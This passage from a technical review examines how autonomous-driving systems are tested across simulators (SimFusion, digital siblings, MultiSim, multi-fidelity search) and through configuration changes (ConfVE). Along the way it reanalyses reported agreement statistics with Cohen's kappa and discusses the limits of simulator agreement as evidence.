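The problem persisted after that version of CARLA. The standards body ASAM finalised version 2.1 of a more expressive OpenSCENARIO language in 2024, and *OSC2Runner* (2026) had to build a multi-stage translator so that CARLA could run scenarios written in it.

Software can automate much of the conversion for a particular pair of simulators. *MultiDrive* (Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues, 2025) connects CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator for motion planners (the modules that choose a car's path), to the three-dimensional simulator BeamNG. CommonRoad describes lanes as polygons, while BeamNG builds a road from a centre line and a width, so the tool converts one into the other before placing the vehicles. In all 80 scenarios checked, the starting positions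 and directions that BeamNG reported matched CommonRoad's. One junction had visual flaws that did not affect the driving. However, every vehicle in BeamNG has to start from a standstill, so a test cannot begin with two cars already travelling at motorway speed.

Two simulators can produce different runs from the same starting positions. CommonRoad moves the car exactly as planned, while in BeamNG a controller steers and accelerates a physically simulated vehicle along the plan. Kaufeld and colleagues varied the radius and angle of a bend and found that the sideways gap between the two paths grew as the bend became sharper. They also drove a touring car, an off-road vehicle and a small city car along one winding road in BeamNG. The shape of the road affected the sideways error more than the choice of vehicle did, although the city car deviated most.

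A comparison is meant to reveal this kind of drift, so testers should not remove it when they align the simulators. They need to match whatever the driving system cannot influence, such as the road, the starting positions and the scripted path of a pedestrian, but the path of the tested car should be free to differ. Discarding every scenario in which that path differed would remove many of the disagreements they wanted to study.

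### Predicting when the cheap simulator is enough

Kaufeld and colleagues measured an average of 14 seconds per scenario in CommonRoad and 182 seconds in BeamNG on the same laptop. Testers have therefore long tried to do part of the work in the faster simulator. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) searched for failures in a low-fidelity simulator, then used them as demonstrations for a second search in a high-fidelity one. The second search adapted the failures to the more detailed simulator and rejected spurious ones, but it still started from failures that the low-fidelity simulator could produce.

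SimFusion, which Sorokin and colleagues released in November 2026, chooses a simulator separately for each scenario. It predicts from the scenario's parameters whether the two simulators will give the same verdict. (The earlier lane-keeping study in Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG also used predicted disagreements to skip runs.) The researchers tested two driving systems:

- Autoware Mini ran in CARLA and in a simple simulator based on ROS, a widely used framework for robot software. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses the road and the car should brake. The run fails if the car comes within one metre of the pedestrian while still moving. In the other, a vehicle cuts in ahead, and the run fails if the time to collision falls below half a second.
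- FrenetiX, a motion planner, ran in BeamNG and CommonRoad, aligned with the tool by Kaufeld and colleagues. Its scenario contains several vehicles and lane changes. A run fails if the car comes within half a metre of another vehicle or ends more than two metres from its goal area.

For Autoware Mini, the researchers checked that the pedestrian followed the same path in both simulators. They set CARLA's time step to 0.15 seconds. At 36 kilometres per hour the car travels 1.5 metres in one step, more than the test oracle's one-metre limit, so the step length alone could change some verdicts near the limit.

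To train the predictor, the team generated 592 scenarios by random sampling and by search, and ran each in both simulators. The predictor learned to classify whether the simulators would agree, using only the scenario's parameters: three for the pedestrian crossing (the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the pedestrian's distance), four for the cut-in and ten for FrenetiX. The team compared four kinds of classifier and kept the best for each scenario type.

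1. The optimiser proposes a scenario.
2. The classifier estimates how likely the simulators are to agree on it.
3. If the estimate reaches a threshold of 0.8, the scenario runs in the low-fidelity simulator. Otherwise it runs in the high-fidelity one.
4. The optimiser receives the resulting scores and compares them directly, whichever simulator produced them.
5. The researchers rerun every low-fidelity failure in the high-fidelity simulator and count only those that recur.

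### How much of the agreement is chance?

Sorokin and colleagues report that the simulators agreed on 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, and conclude that runs that take little compute can replace many that take more. But only 1.7% of the scenarios, about ten of the 592, failed in both simulators, so almost all the agreement was on scenarios that passed in both.

Two simulators can often agree on passes without any connection between their verdicts. Suppose each fails a random 10% of scenarios. Both will pass 81% of them and both will fail 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

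κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If one simulator reports failures in a fraction f of the scenarios and the other in a fraction g, chance agreement is fg + (1 − f)(1 − g).

The paper does not report kappa, but it can be calculated from a footnote that gives the low-fidelity simulator's precision and recall, taking the high-fidelity verdict as the truth. Precision for failures is the share of low-fidelity failures that also fail in the high-fidelity simulator, and recall is the share of high-fidelity failures that the low-fidelity simulator also finds. For one system, precision is 9.3% and recall is 25.4%, so for every shared failure there are about 9.8 failures only in the low-fidelity simulator and 2.9 only in the high-fidelity one. The precision for passes, 93.9%, implies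 about 45 shared passes per shared failure. Shared failures are therefore about one in 59 scenarios, which matches the reported 1.7%. The same calculation for the other system completes the table.

| | System with 78.5% agreement | System with 62.3% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in both | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| Fail in both | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Fail only in the low-fidelity simulator | 16.5% | 24.4% |
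| Fail only in the high-fidelity simulator | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 77.5% | 66.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.04 | −0.13 |

The first pair of simulators agreed one percentage point more often than chance, and the second pair four points less often. If the 592 scenarios were split evenly between the two systems, each kappa would have a margin of error of up to about 0.2, so neither is clearly different from zero.

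When one outcome is rare, kappa tends to be low and can make a useful test look worthless, but rarity does not explain the low values here. With the same failure rates, kappa would have been 0.49 for the first pair and 0.67 for the second if every high-fidelity failure had also occurred in the low-fidelity simulator. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only 7% in the first pair and 4% in the second failed in both.

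The results of Borg and colleagues give kappas of 0.11 for the scenarios found in PreScan and 0.88 for those found in Pro-SiVIC. Different simulators can therefore agree well above chance, but high agreement on one set of scenarios does not guarantee it on another.

### False alarms and missed failures

SimFusion takes the high-fidelity simulator as its reference, so each disagreement is either a false alarm (a failure only in the low-fidelity simulator) or a missed failure (a failure only in the high-fidelity simulator). Rerunning a scenario in the high-fidelity simulator exposes a false alarm but takes some computing time. Nobody reruns a scenario that passed in the low-fidelity simulator, so a missed failure stays hidden.

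The first version of the paper, dated 26 November 2026, contradicts itself about which error is more common. The text describes missed failures as substantially more frequent than false alarms, but the footnote implies the opposite for both systems, with 16.5% false alarms against 5.0% missed failures for one and 24.4% against 13.3% for the other. The footnote's figures also match the agreement rates in the text only if its two system names are swapped. Its Autoware figures give an agreement of 62.3%, which the text reports for FrenetiX, and its FrenetiX figures give 78.5%, which the text reports for Autoware.

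Kappa does not depend on how these contradictions are resolved. Exchanging false alarms and missed failures changes neither the observed nor the chance agreement, and swapping the system names only changes which kappa belongs to which system. The practical advice does depend on the resolution, because the low-compute simulator mostly wastes time if false alarms dominate, whereas a pass in it is weak evidence of safety if missed failures dominate.

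A later check measured missed failures directly but did not resolve the contradiction. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator during SimFusion's searches and ran them in the high-fidelity one. The failure rate was 20% in the pedestrian scenario, which used Autoware, and 16% for FrenetiX. With the system names corrected, the footnote implies 6% for Autoware and 18% for FrenetiX. If the footnote also swapped the two kinds of error, it implies 18% and 29%. The Autoware result fits the second reading better, and the FrenetiX result fits the first. The sampled tests also came from searches for dangerous scenarios, so their failure rates may not match those of the original 592.

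These rates matter more for declaring a scenario safe than for finding failures. In the pedestrian scenario, an average of at most 169 tests per search ran only in the simulator that needs less compute. If 20% of those were missed failures, each search missed up to 34 failures on average while finding 247. That may be acceptable in a search, but not for a developer who takes each pass in that simulator as evidence that the car brakes in time, since about one in five passes would be a failure in CARLA. CARLA's result may also be wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the reported benefits of combining simulators do not establish that simulators that agree with each other also agree with a physical vehicle.

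### What the prediction adds

SimFusion found more failures than three other methods. Two of these searched in only one simulator. The third used a surrogate model, which predicts a scenario's fitness scores without running it. The search accepted the prediction if it was clearly a pass or a fail, even allowing for the model's usual error, and otherwise ran the high-fidelity simulator. All methods had the same time budget for each scenario type. The table gives the average number of failures confirmed in the high-fidelity simulator over six searches.

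| Method | Pedestrian crossing (3 hours) | Cut-in (2.5 hours) | FrenetiX (6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity only | 16.7 | 0 | 6.2 |
| High-fidelity only | 76.2 | 128.7 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate model | 164.0 | 87.7 | 36.5 |
| SimFusion | 246.8 | 177.3 | 43.8 |

Averaged over the three scenario types, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the high-fidelity search and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. It made 31% fewer high-fidelity runs than the high-fidelity search. The low-fidelity search ran the most tests but found the fewest real failures. In the cut-in scenario, it ran about 600 tests per search and found none.

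SimFusion's gain came only partly from saving computing time and mainly from a larger share of its tests failing. In the pedestrian scenario, it ran 14% more tests than the high-fidelity search but found more than three times as many failures. In the cut-in scenario, it ran slightly fewer tests and still found 38% more failures. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the search explores the possible scenarios differently in each simulator, so using both uncovers failures that one alone would miss.

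That explanation does not require an accurate prediction, and the classifiers' scores are modest. Their F1 scores were 0.87 for the pedestrian scenario, 0.86 for the cut-in and 0.75 for FrenetiX. A rule that always predicted "agree" would score about 0.88 on the Autoware data, where the simulators agreed 78.5% of the time, and 0.77 on the FrenetiX data, where they agreed 62.3% of the time. F1 favours this rule because it ignores correctly predicted disagreements, which the routing depends on. Precision is more informative. When the FrenetiX classifier predicted agreement, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 62% for the constant rule, so it had learned something. For Autoware, precision was 79% to 80%, barely above the constant rule's 78.5%.

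The researchers tested the value of the prediction by replacing the classifier with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this random version for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX, and both differences were statistically significant. The classifier therefore helps, but most of the gain over the high-fidelity search comes from using two simulators. Assuming random selection had the same time budget, it found about 36 failures per FrenetiX search, compared with 16 for the high-fidelity search and 44 for SimFusion, so random mixing accounts for about 70% of the improvement. The same calculation for Autoware gives a similar share. These results don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that the gains come from the learned prediction rather than from combining two simulators.

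The extra failures were also partly repetitive. The researchers grouped failures by features such as speed and distance. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion covered 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the high-fidelity search, but its failures were spread less evenly among them, with an entropy score of 43% compared with 80%. The number of failures in this scenario therefore overstates the variety of problems found.

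SimFusion needed an average of 44 seconds per confirmed failure in the pedestrian scenario. This figure is the three-hour budget divided by 247 failures, so it leaves out the time spent rerunning failures found in low-fidelity simulation to confirm them, and the 7.4 hours needed to collect the training data. Sorokin and colleagues spread the collection time over six searches and arrive at 62 seconds, compared with 99 for the surrogate. For a single search the figure would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds of the plain high-fidelity search, which needs no training. SimFusion takes less time per failure than the high-fidelity search once the training data is used for at least two searches.

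### Changing the fidelity within one simulator

A tester can avoid the alignment problem by using one simulator at several levels of detail. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026) varied the frame rate of MetaDrive between 10 and 60 frames per second. A run at 10 frames per second takes a sixth as much computation as one at 60. They ran 1,000 scenarios at four frame rates and gave each run a driving score between 0 and 1. The score falls if the vehicle collides, spends time outside its lane or doesn't finish the route. For 92.5% of the scenarios, the score changed by less than 0.05 from one rate to the next.

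This effect is much smaller than the disagreements between separate simulators, as expected when the roads, vehicles and sensors stay the same. The figures are not directly comparable, though, because a small change in score can cross a pass or fail threshold, and small changes over three steps can add up. The researchers also checked for chance variation by running 9,729 scenarios twice at the highest frame rate. Only 1.5% gave a different score when compared to five significant digits.

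Their search tool trains a model to predict the score at each frame rate and uses the lowest rate whose predicted score is close enough to the one at 60 frames. At least 10% of runs use the highest rate regardless of the prediction, because early versions relied too heavily on low-rate runs and settled on misleading scenarios. Over the whole budget, the tool was 16.8% more efficient than the same kind of search run only at 60 frames. The advantage came early, and by the end the two searches had found equally severe scenarios.

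The researchers looked for features, such as particular road shapes, that would identify the sensitive scenarios in advance, and found none. Their model still explained 83% of the variation in driving scores across scenarios and frame rates. This shows that the model can predict how well the car drives, which is easier than predicting where changing the frame rate will alter the outcome.

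## How can testers find failures that occur in more than one simulator?

A search in only one simulator can spend hours refining roads that fail because of that simulator's errors. Rerunning the failures in a second simulator afterwards exposes many of these roads, but it doesn't recover the lost time. Researchers working on lane-keeping systems have therefore made the second simulator part of test generation. The digital siblings method runs a separate search in each simulator and then compares the two. MultiSim, a later method, runs every road in both simulators during a single search.

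### Digital siblings

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) introduced digital siblings for testers who have no digital twin, a simulator that copies one particular vehicle. Building a twin can take up to five years, and companies that own one rarely share it. Digital siblings are two general-purpose simulators, here BeamNG and Udacity, used together in place of the twin. If the simulators differ enough to have different errors, a failure that occurs in both should be more likely to occur in the twin.

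The method sorts roads into a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds roads of similar shape. One axis is the number of turns and the other is the sharpest curvature. Without the map, fifty variants of one difficult bend would look like fifty different failures. The method has five steps.

1. The testers train the driving model on equal numbers of images from each simulator, so that an unfamiliar look does not cause failures by itself.
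2. They search each simulator separately with DeepHyperion, a test generator that alters a road, runs it and looks up its cell. If the cell is occupied, DeepHyperion keeps the road on which the car drove worse, until the cell holds a failure. It therefore collects bad driving on many shapes of road instead of converging on one. The testers repeat the search several times and pool the roads.
3. They migrate the roads, which means running BeamNG's roads in Udacity and Udacity's roads in BeamNG.
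4. For each simulator, they calculate the failure probability in every cell. If n₁ of its N₁ own roads and n₂ of the N₂ migrated roads fail, the probability is (n₁ + n₂) / (N₁ + N₂).
5. They merge the two maps by multiplying the probabilities cell by cell.

As an invented example, suppose a cell contains ten roads, and the car fails on five of them in BeamNG and six in Udacity. The merged probability is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the car never fails in one simulator, the merged probability is zero however often it fails in the other, so the siblings show a failure only in cells where the car fails in both.

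In one cell of the real maps, with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG. The merged value was zero, and the car did not fail in the twin either. In another cell, with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, the car failed on every road in both Udacity and BeamNG, and on half of those roads in the twin.

The multiplication compares cells rather than individual roads, so it cannot show how many roads failed in both simulators. In the invented cell, that number could be anywhere from one to five. The product of 0.3 corresponds to three roads, the number expected if the failures in the two simulators were unrelated. Migration has already produced both verdicts for every road, so a tester could count the shared failures directly.

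### How well the siblings predicted the twin

Biagiola and colleagues tested three lane-keeping networks, Chauffeur (100,000 parameters), DAVE-2 (2.8 million) and Epoch (26 million). They trained each network once on plain simulator images and once on images that another network had altered to look like photographs. DeepHyperion generated 10,260 roads. The researchers then ran these roads in the digital twin, which was the simulator of the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric model car.

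They compared each map with the twin's in two ways. The correlation measures how closely the failure probabilities in the cells match. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a map ranks cells where the car failed at least once in the twin above cells where it never failed. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2 here because failures were rare.

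| Network and images | Correlation: BeamNG | Udacity | Siblings | Area: BeamNG | Udacity | Siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, plain | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| DAVE-2, photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
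| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

The siblings came first in four of the six cases on each measure, but their advantage over BeamNG alone was small. Averaged over the six cases, the area was 0.60 for the siblings, 0.58 for BeamNG and 0.50 for Udacity. The siblings help more by protecting testers from choosing the worse simulator, since a tester without a twin cannot know which one that is. This protection failed once, for Epoch with photo-like images, where the siblings' correlation was lower than that of either simulator.

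A continuous score sometimes predicted the twin's failures much better than counting failures. As the score, the researchers used the car's largest distance from the centre of the lane in each sibling, and they merged the maps by keeping the smaller value. For Chauffeur with plain images, the area rose from 0.742 to 0.940, because a near miss in the siblings often corresponded to a failure in the twin. BeamNG alone also reached 0.940, so the improvement came from the score rather than the second simulator.

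The researchers also compared steering errors on recorded images, without letting the networks drive. DAVE-2, trained on photo-like images, made smaller errors on BeamNG's images than on the twin's, and larger errors on Udacity's. The pooled errors from BeamNG and Udacity were distributed more like the twin's than the errors from either alone. The product of two failure probabilities is never higher than the lower one, so multiplying them can remove false alarms but cannot balance errors in this way or restore a failure that one sibling misses.

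The twin is itself a simulator. Earlier work had found that three driving models produced statistically indistinguishable steering angles in the twin and in the physical car. This supports using the twin but does not show that the same roads cause failures in both. MultiSim later used the same Donkey simulator as one of three equals, and its results had to be confirmed in the others.

### How MultiSim searches two simulators at once

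With digital siblings, each search can still favour roads that fail in only one simulator, because the results are compared only after the search. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, which compares them during the search. It runs each candidate road in two simulators and uses both results to decide which roads to develop further.

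Each road has five segments and is described by ten numbers:

x = (α₁, …, α₅, l₁, …, l₅).

Here αᵢ is the direction of a segment in degrees and lᵢ its length in metres. The segments determine a series of control points, and the program draws a smooth curve through them. To combine two roads, the optimiser swaps all their segments after a randomly chosen one. If a new road crosses itself, leaves the map or bends too sharply, the optimiser replaces it with a random one.

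After running a road, MultiSim gives it four scores:

F(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), f_d(x), f_a(x)).

The scores f₁ and f₂ are the cross-track errors, the car's largest distance from the lane's centre in each simulator. The disagreement term f_d is the difference between them, or the average difference if there are more than two simulators. The diversity term f_a measures how far the road is from earlier roads in an archive, with each of the ten numbers scaled to between 0 and 1. The optimiser maximises f₁, f₂ and f_a and minimises f_d.

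For example, an invented road A has the vector (0, 25, 60, 40, 10, 15, 12, 18, 10, 20). The car deviates by 2.6 metres in BeamNG and 2.4 metres in Donkey, so the disagreement is 0.2. The closest road in the archive has the same angles, but four of its segments are 3 metres longer or shorter. Lengths range from 10 to 20 metres, so each 3-metre difference counts as 0.3, and the distance between the two roads is √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6. The table compares road A with three other invented roads.

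| Road | BeamNG error (m) | Donkey error (m) | Disagreement (m) | Distance from archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

MultiSim ranks roads by dominance instead of adding their four scores together. One road dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Road A dominates road C because it is better on all four. It does not dominate road B, which has a larger error in BeamNG, or road D, on which the simulators agree perfectly. Roads A, B and D therefore share the top rank, and the optimiser may develop any of them. The disagreement score counts against failures in a single simulator but does not exclude them. It also rewards easy roads such as D, on which the car drives well in every simulator.

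At the end of the search, MultiSim reports only roads with an error above 2.2 metres in both simulators, so it includes road A and excludes road B. The researchers then sort the reported roads into a feature map and pick three at random from each cell that contains failures. In one example, a map of 412 roads had 48 occupied cells, 13 of which contained failures. The researchers run each chosen road five times in the third simulator, which they did not use in the search. They count a failure as confirmed only if it recurs in all five runs.

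### What the combined search found

The researchers first tested DAVE-2, running ten six-hour searches for every combination of simulators. For the digital siblings, they replaced DeepHyperion with MultiSim's search algorithm. Each sibling search ran for a quarter of the six hours, and migration took up the rest. Averaged over the combinations, 70% of the sampled MultiSim failures were confirmed, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. The rates varied widely between combinations. Some of the table's figures come from Stocco's (2026) summer-school lecture, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*. The two approximate values are derived from the averages.

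| Search for DAVE-2 failures | Simulators used for confirmation | Share confirmed | Hours to first confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSim, BeamNG and Donkey | Udacity | 99% | 2.4 |
| MultiSim, BeamNG and Udacity | Donkey | 55% | 3.3 |
| MultiSim, Udacity and Donkey | BeamNG | about 56% | 2.1 |
| Digital siblings, BeamNG and Donkey | Udacity | 90% | 3.4 |
| BeamNG only | Donkey and Udacity | 62% | 1.5 |
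| Donkey only | BeamNG and Udacity | 46% | 1.3 |
| Udacity only | BeamNG and Donkey | about 33% | 1.4 |

The comparison with single-simulator searches is uneven. A failure from BeamNG alone has to recur in two further simulators, while a failure from BeamNG and Donkey together has to recur in only one. The chance of passing both checks is

P(Donkey and Udacity) = P(Donkey) × P(Udacity, given Donkey).

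If 63% of BeamNG's failures recur in Donkey and 99% of those also recur in Udacity, then 62% of BeamNG's failures recur in both. These rates are invented, but they would produce the gap between 62% and 99% even if the search were no better. A tester could then get an equally reliable list by rerunning BeamNG's failures in Donkey and dropping those that don't recur.

The number of confirmed failures is a fairer measure. MultiSim with BeamNG and Donkey found an average of 23 per search, not significantly different from any single-simulator search, and took longer than those searches to find the first one. Its advantage is that it leaves testers far fewer unconfirmed failures to sort out. Compared with digital siblings on the same two simulators, MultiSim found significantly more confirmed failures and found the first one sooner, but the difference between 99% and 90% was not significant.

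The 99% also depends on which simulator confirmed the failures. For every 100 confirmed failures, the BeamNG and Donkey search produced about one unconfirmed failure, while each of the two pairs that included Udacity produced about 80. DAVE-2 apparently fails most readily in Udacity. Sorokin and colleagues blame the car's weaker steering there for spurious failures during the search, and suggest that it also made Udacity look more reliable when they used it for confirmation. If the car fails on nearly every difficult road in a simulator, that simulator will confirm almost any failure, whatever its cause.

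The researchers later added two more driving models: ViT, which uses a vision transformer, and TCP, which steers more sharply in bends than the other two. BeamNG and Donkey again did well on ViT, with 98% confirmed. The same pair reached only about 26% on TCP, where BeamNG and Udacity did best.

Sorokin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kind of weakness each driving system has. BeamNG and Donkey differ in their physics, which may help expose control problems. BeamNG and Udacity also differ in rendering and camera model, which may help expose perception problems. The best pair of simulators would then depend on how the driving system tends to fail, which a tester may not know beforehand.

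However, changing the pair also changes the simulator used to confirm the failures. With three simulators, each pair leaves only one for confirmation, so the results cannot separate the two effects. Using a fourth simulator to confirm the failures from every pair would separate them. BeamNG and Udacity also ran on different computers, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the results. They note that this pair did not outperform the others, but it did on TCP.

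MultiSim also needs twice as many simulations per road as a search in one simulator. The two simulations can run in parallel if enough computers are available, but the total computation stays the same. Integration is the bigger obstacle for complete driving systems such as Autoware and Apollo, because each is usually tied to one simulator and a tester would have to match traffic, sensors and appearance across several. The experiments so far cover only lane-keeping on empty roads.

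### Skipping roads on which the simulators will disagree

Many of MultiSim's runs test roads that cause a failure in only one simulator, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict which roads will do this. For DAVE-2, they took roads from five ordinary MultiSim searches and five searches that rewarded disagreement, which gave 580 roads where the simulators agreed and 572 where they disagreed. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted disagreement best, with F1 scores of 83% for DAVE-2, 74% for ViT and 78% for TCP. MultiSim discards a road without running it in either simulator if the predicted probability of disagreement is above 70%.

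The table gives the averages for the BeamNG and Donkey pair over ten searches for DAVE-2 and six each for ViT and TCP.

| | Confirmed failures: without predictor | With | Share confirmed: without | With | Time budget used before the first: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 98.5% | 92.9% | 39.7% | 34.0% |
| ViT | 15.5 | 15.8 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 34.2% | 43% |
| TCP | 4.1 | 8.3 | 25.9% | 44.3% | 40.6% | 39.8% |

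Sorokin and colleagues report that the predictor raised both the number of confirmed failures and the share of failures confirmed by about 38% on average. The 38% is correct only for the number, which rose by 10%, 2% and 102% for the three models. The share rose by about 22% on average and fell for DAVE-2. Nearly all the improvement comes from TCP, whose results varied widely. Without the predictor, TCP's standard deviation was 4.8 failures, which was larger than its average.

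A clearer benefit is consistency. The standard deviation of the number of confirmed failures fell from 13.1 to 7.3 for DAVE-2 and from 8.3 to 2.0 for ViT. A tester who can run only one search is therefore less likely to get a poor result.

The predicted disagreements lie mostly between the passing and failing cells of the feature map. Small differences in driving can change the test result there, so the researchers take the pattern as a sign that the classifier works well. But these roads also mark the limit of what the driving system can handle, so a developer who wants to know how tight a bend DAVE-2 can manage would lose some of the most informative tests.

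### Agreement is not truth

A failure counts as confirmed when it recurs in another simulator, not on a real road. Stocco concludes in his lecture that agreement between simulators makes detected failures more valid, but in the MultiSim experiments "valid" means only that the failure recurred. Whether agreement also makes a failure more likely to be real depends on how often the simulators make the same mistakes and how many real failures each one misses.

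To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that a car would fail on 100 roads in reality and pass on another 100. Each simulator reproduces 70 of the real failures and produces 10 false ones, independently of the other simulators.

| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures reported | False failures reported | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| Both of two simulators | 49 | 1 | 98% |
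| All three simulators | 34 | 0.1 | 99.7% |
| At least two of three simulators | 78 | 3 | 97% |

Requiring every simulator to agree makes the reported failures more trustworthy but discards many real ones. MultiSim's experiments used this rule, counting a failure as confirmed only if it occurred in all three simulators. A majority vote does better in this example, with more real failures than one simulator finds and few false ones. Sorokin and colleagues recommend using an odd number of simulators to reach a consensus but did not test a majority rule.

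The benefit of requiring simulators to agree disappears if they share their errors. Suppose two simulators produce the same 10 false failures but still miss real ones independently. Keeping only the failures that occur in both leaves 49 real and 10 false ones, so 83% are real, compared with 88% from one simulator. Udacity and Donkey could plausibly share errors because both run on Unity.

Testers can also miss real faults if they discard failures that occur in only one simulator. In BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes crossed into the left lane when a segment shorter than 15 metres led into a left turn. The researchers suspect that the network mistook the next visible stretch of road for a straight continuation. In Donkey, the car stayed in its lane, so MultiSim discards the failure as invalid. But cutting across the oncoming lane would be dangerous on a real road, and the suspected cause is the network's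 perception, not BeamNG's physics.

A rule that requires a test to fail in both simulators may often drop failures when one simulator is much simpler than the other. In the SimFusion experiments by Sorokin and colleagues, this rule would have dropped every failure that the low-fidelity simulator missed.

Testers usually cannot repair a commercial simulator or even read its code, and tests on real vehicles are expensive. Biagiola and colleagues defend their approach mainly by arguing that a cautious list of likely failures makes the best use of a limited budget for such tests. This is a good reason for starting track tests with the failures on which the simulators agree, but it does not justify treating the remaining ones as harmless.

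Sorokin and colleagues also note that testers can relax the requirement that a test fail in every run, and they expect this to be necessary with more diverse simulators. They recommend that scenario descriptions specify the vehicle's characteristics, which would help prevent mismatches such as Udacity's weaker steering. Even with both changes, testers would still miss a failure that only one simulator can produce.

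### Searching for disagreement instead

MultiSim can also search for the roads it normally avoids, those on which the simulators disagree. If the optimiser is set to increase the disagreement term, road B in the invented example ranks first of the four, because its errors differ by 1.8 metres. The researchers used this version to collect training data for the classifier, and suggest using it to start investigating why simulators disagree.

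They propose fitting decision trees or rules to the resulting roads and driving records. A tree might show, for example, that most disagreements between BeamNG and Donkey occur on short segments before a left turn. The tester could then inspect a few typical runs instead of hundreds, but would still have to find out whether the camera image, the vehicle's physics or the driving network caused the disagreements.

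## What errors appear when only the configuration changes?

In a configuration comparison, the tester changes a single setting and counts a failure only if it did not occur in a baseline run with the original setting. Researchers have used this design to study driving software options, damaged sensors and drone control parameters.

### What counts as a new failure

The new failures are those that occur with the changed setting but not in the baseline runs. Chance variation can make this rule include failures that the change didn't cause and miss failures that it did.

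Suppose a failure occurs in 5% of runs whatever the setting. It has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never appearing in ten baseline runs. If the tester then tries 20 other settings once each, it has a 64% chance of appearing at least once. The tester therefore has a 38% chance of blaming a setting that has no effect. Now suppose a setting raises a failure rate from 10% to 90%. The failure has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten baseline runs, in which case the tester wrongly discards it as an old failure. Comparing the failure rates under each setting avoids both mistakes.

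The rule also ignores failures that disappear when the setting changes, although these may point to a better default.

### Options of the driving software

Apollo's configuration files contain 1,943 options that affect the running software, and Autoware's contain 2,475. *Misconfiguration Software Testing for Failure Emergence in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2024) presented ConfVE, the first automated tool for testing such options in driving software. Earlier tools searched for difficult traffic scenarios and left every option at its default. An earlier study cited in the paper traced 27% of bugs in Apollo and Autoware to incorrect configurations.

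In Apollo 7.0, the researchers tested the configuration file of the planning module, which has 277 options. ConfVE works as follows:

1. Four existing test generators supply traffic scenarios. ConfVE selects ten, preferring scenarios with rare violations, many different planning decisions and winding routes.
2. It runs each scenario ten times with the default configuration and records every violation.
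3. A genetic algorithm creates new configurations, starting from the defaults. A mutation changes one option, for example by drawing a new number or turning "true" into "false". A crossover swaps part of one configuration with the same part of another.
4. ConfVE replays the scenarios with each configuration and looks for violations that are missing from the baseline.
5. It favours configurations that cause many new violations of many types, and repeats the process until ten hours have passed.

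A violation rarely recurs at exactly the same place, so ConfVE compares features such as the car's position, speed and heading. It treats a violation as new if its type never occurred in the baseline, or if a clustering algorithm finds no similar one there. ConfVE counts a collision only if the moving car hits something in front of it, which excluded 196 of 278 collisions. This filter is useful because the other road users follow recorded paths and cannot brake for a car that drives more slowly with its new settings.

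Extreme values are also a problem because they often stop a module from working. The car then never leaves its starting position, so the test can't expose any other error. ConfVE responds by narrowing the option's range. For example, if the default is 1 and a value of 5,000 stops a module, it later tries only values below 5,000.

ConfVE found 1,818 different new violations, 1,492 in Apollo and 326 in Autoware.

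| Violation | Number found |
|---|---|
| Driving on a lane boundary for too long | 415 |
| Braking too hard | 380 |
| A module does not start | 375 |
| Speeding | 223 |
| A module starts but does not work properly | 182 |
| A module responds too late | 95 |
| Changing lanes in a junction | 90 |
| Accelerating too fast | 39 |
| Collision | 19 |

Only 1% of the violations were collisions, and 36% were module failures. ConfVE found 27% more violations than pairwise testing, a standard method that covers combinations of two option values at a time, in the same amount of time. Excluding module failures, the advantage grows to 65% (1,166 violations against 708), probably because ConfVE wastes less time on values that stop the car from driving.

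ConfVE does not identify the option responsible for a violation. Each mutation changes one option, but the changes accumulate, so a later configuration may differ from the default in many options. A tester would have to reset the options one by one to find the cause. Chen and colleagues leave this to other tools, such as *ROCAS* (2024), which searches for the misconfiguration behind an accident.

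### Sensor faults

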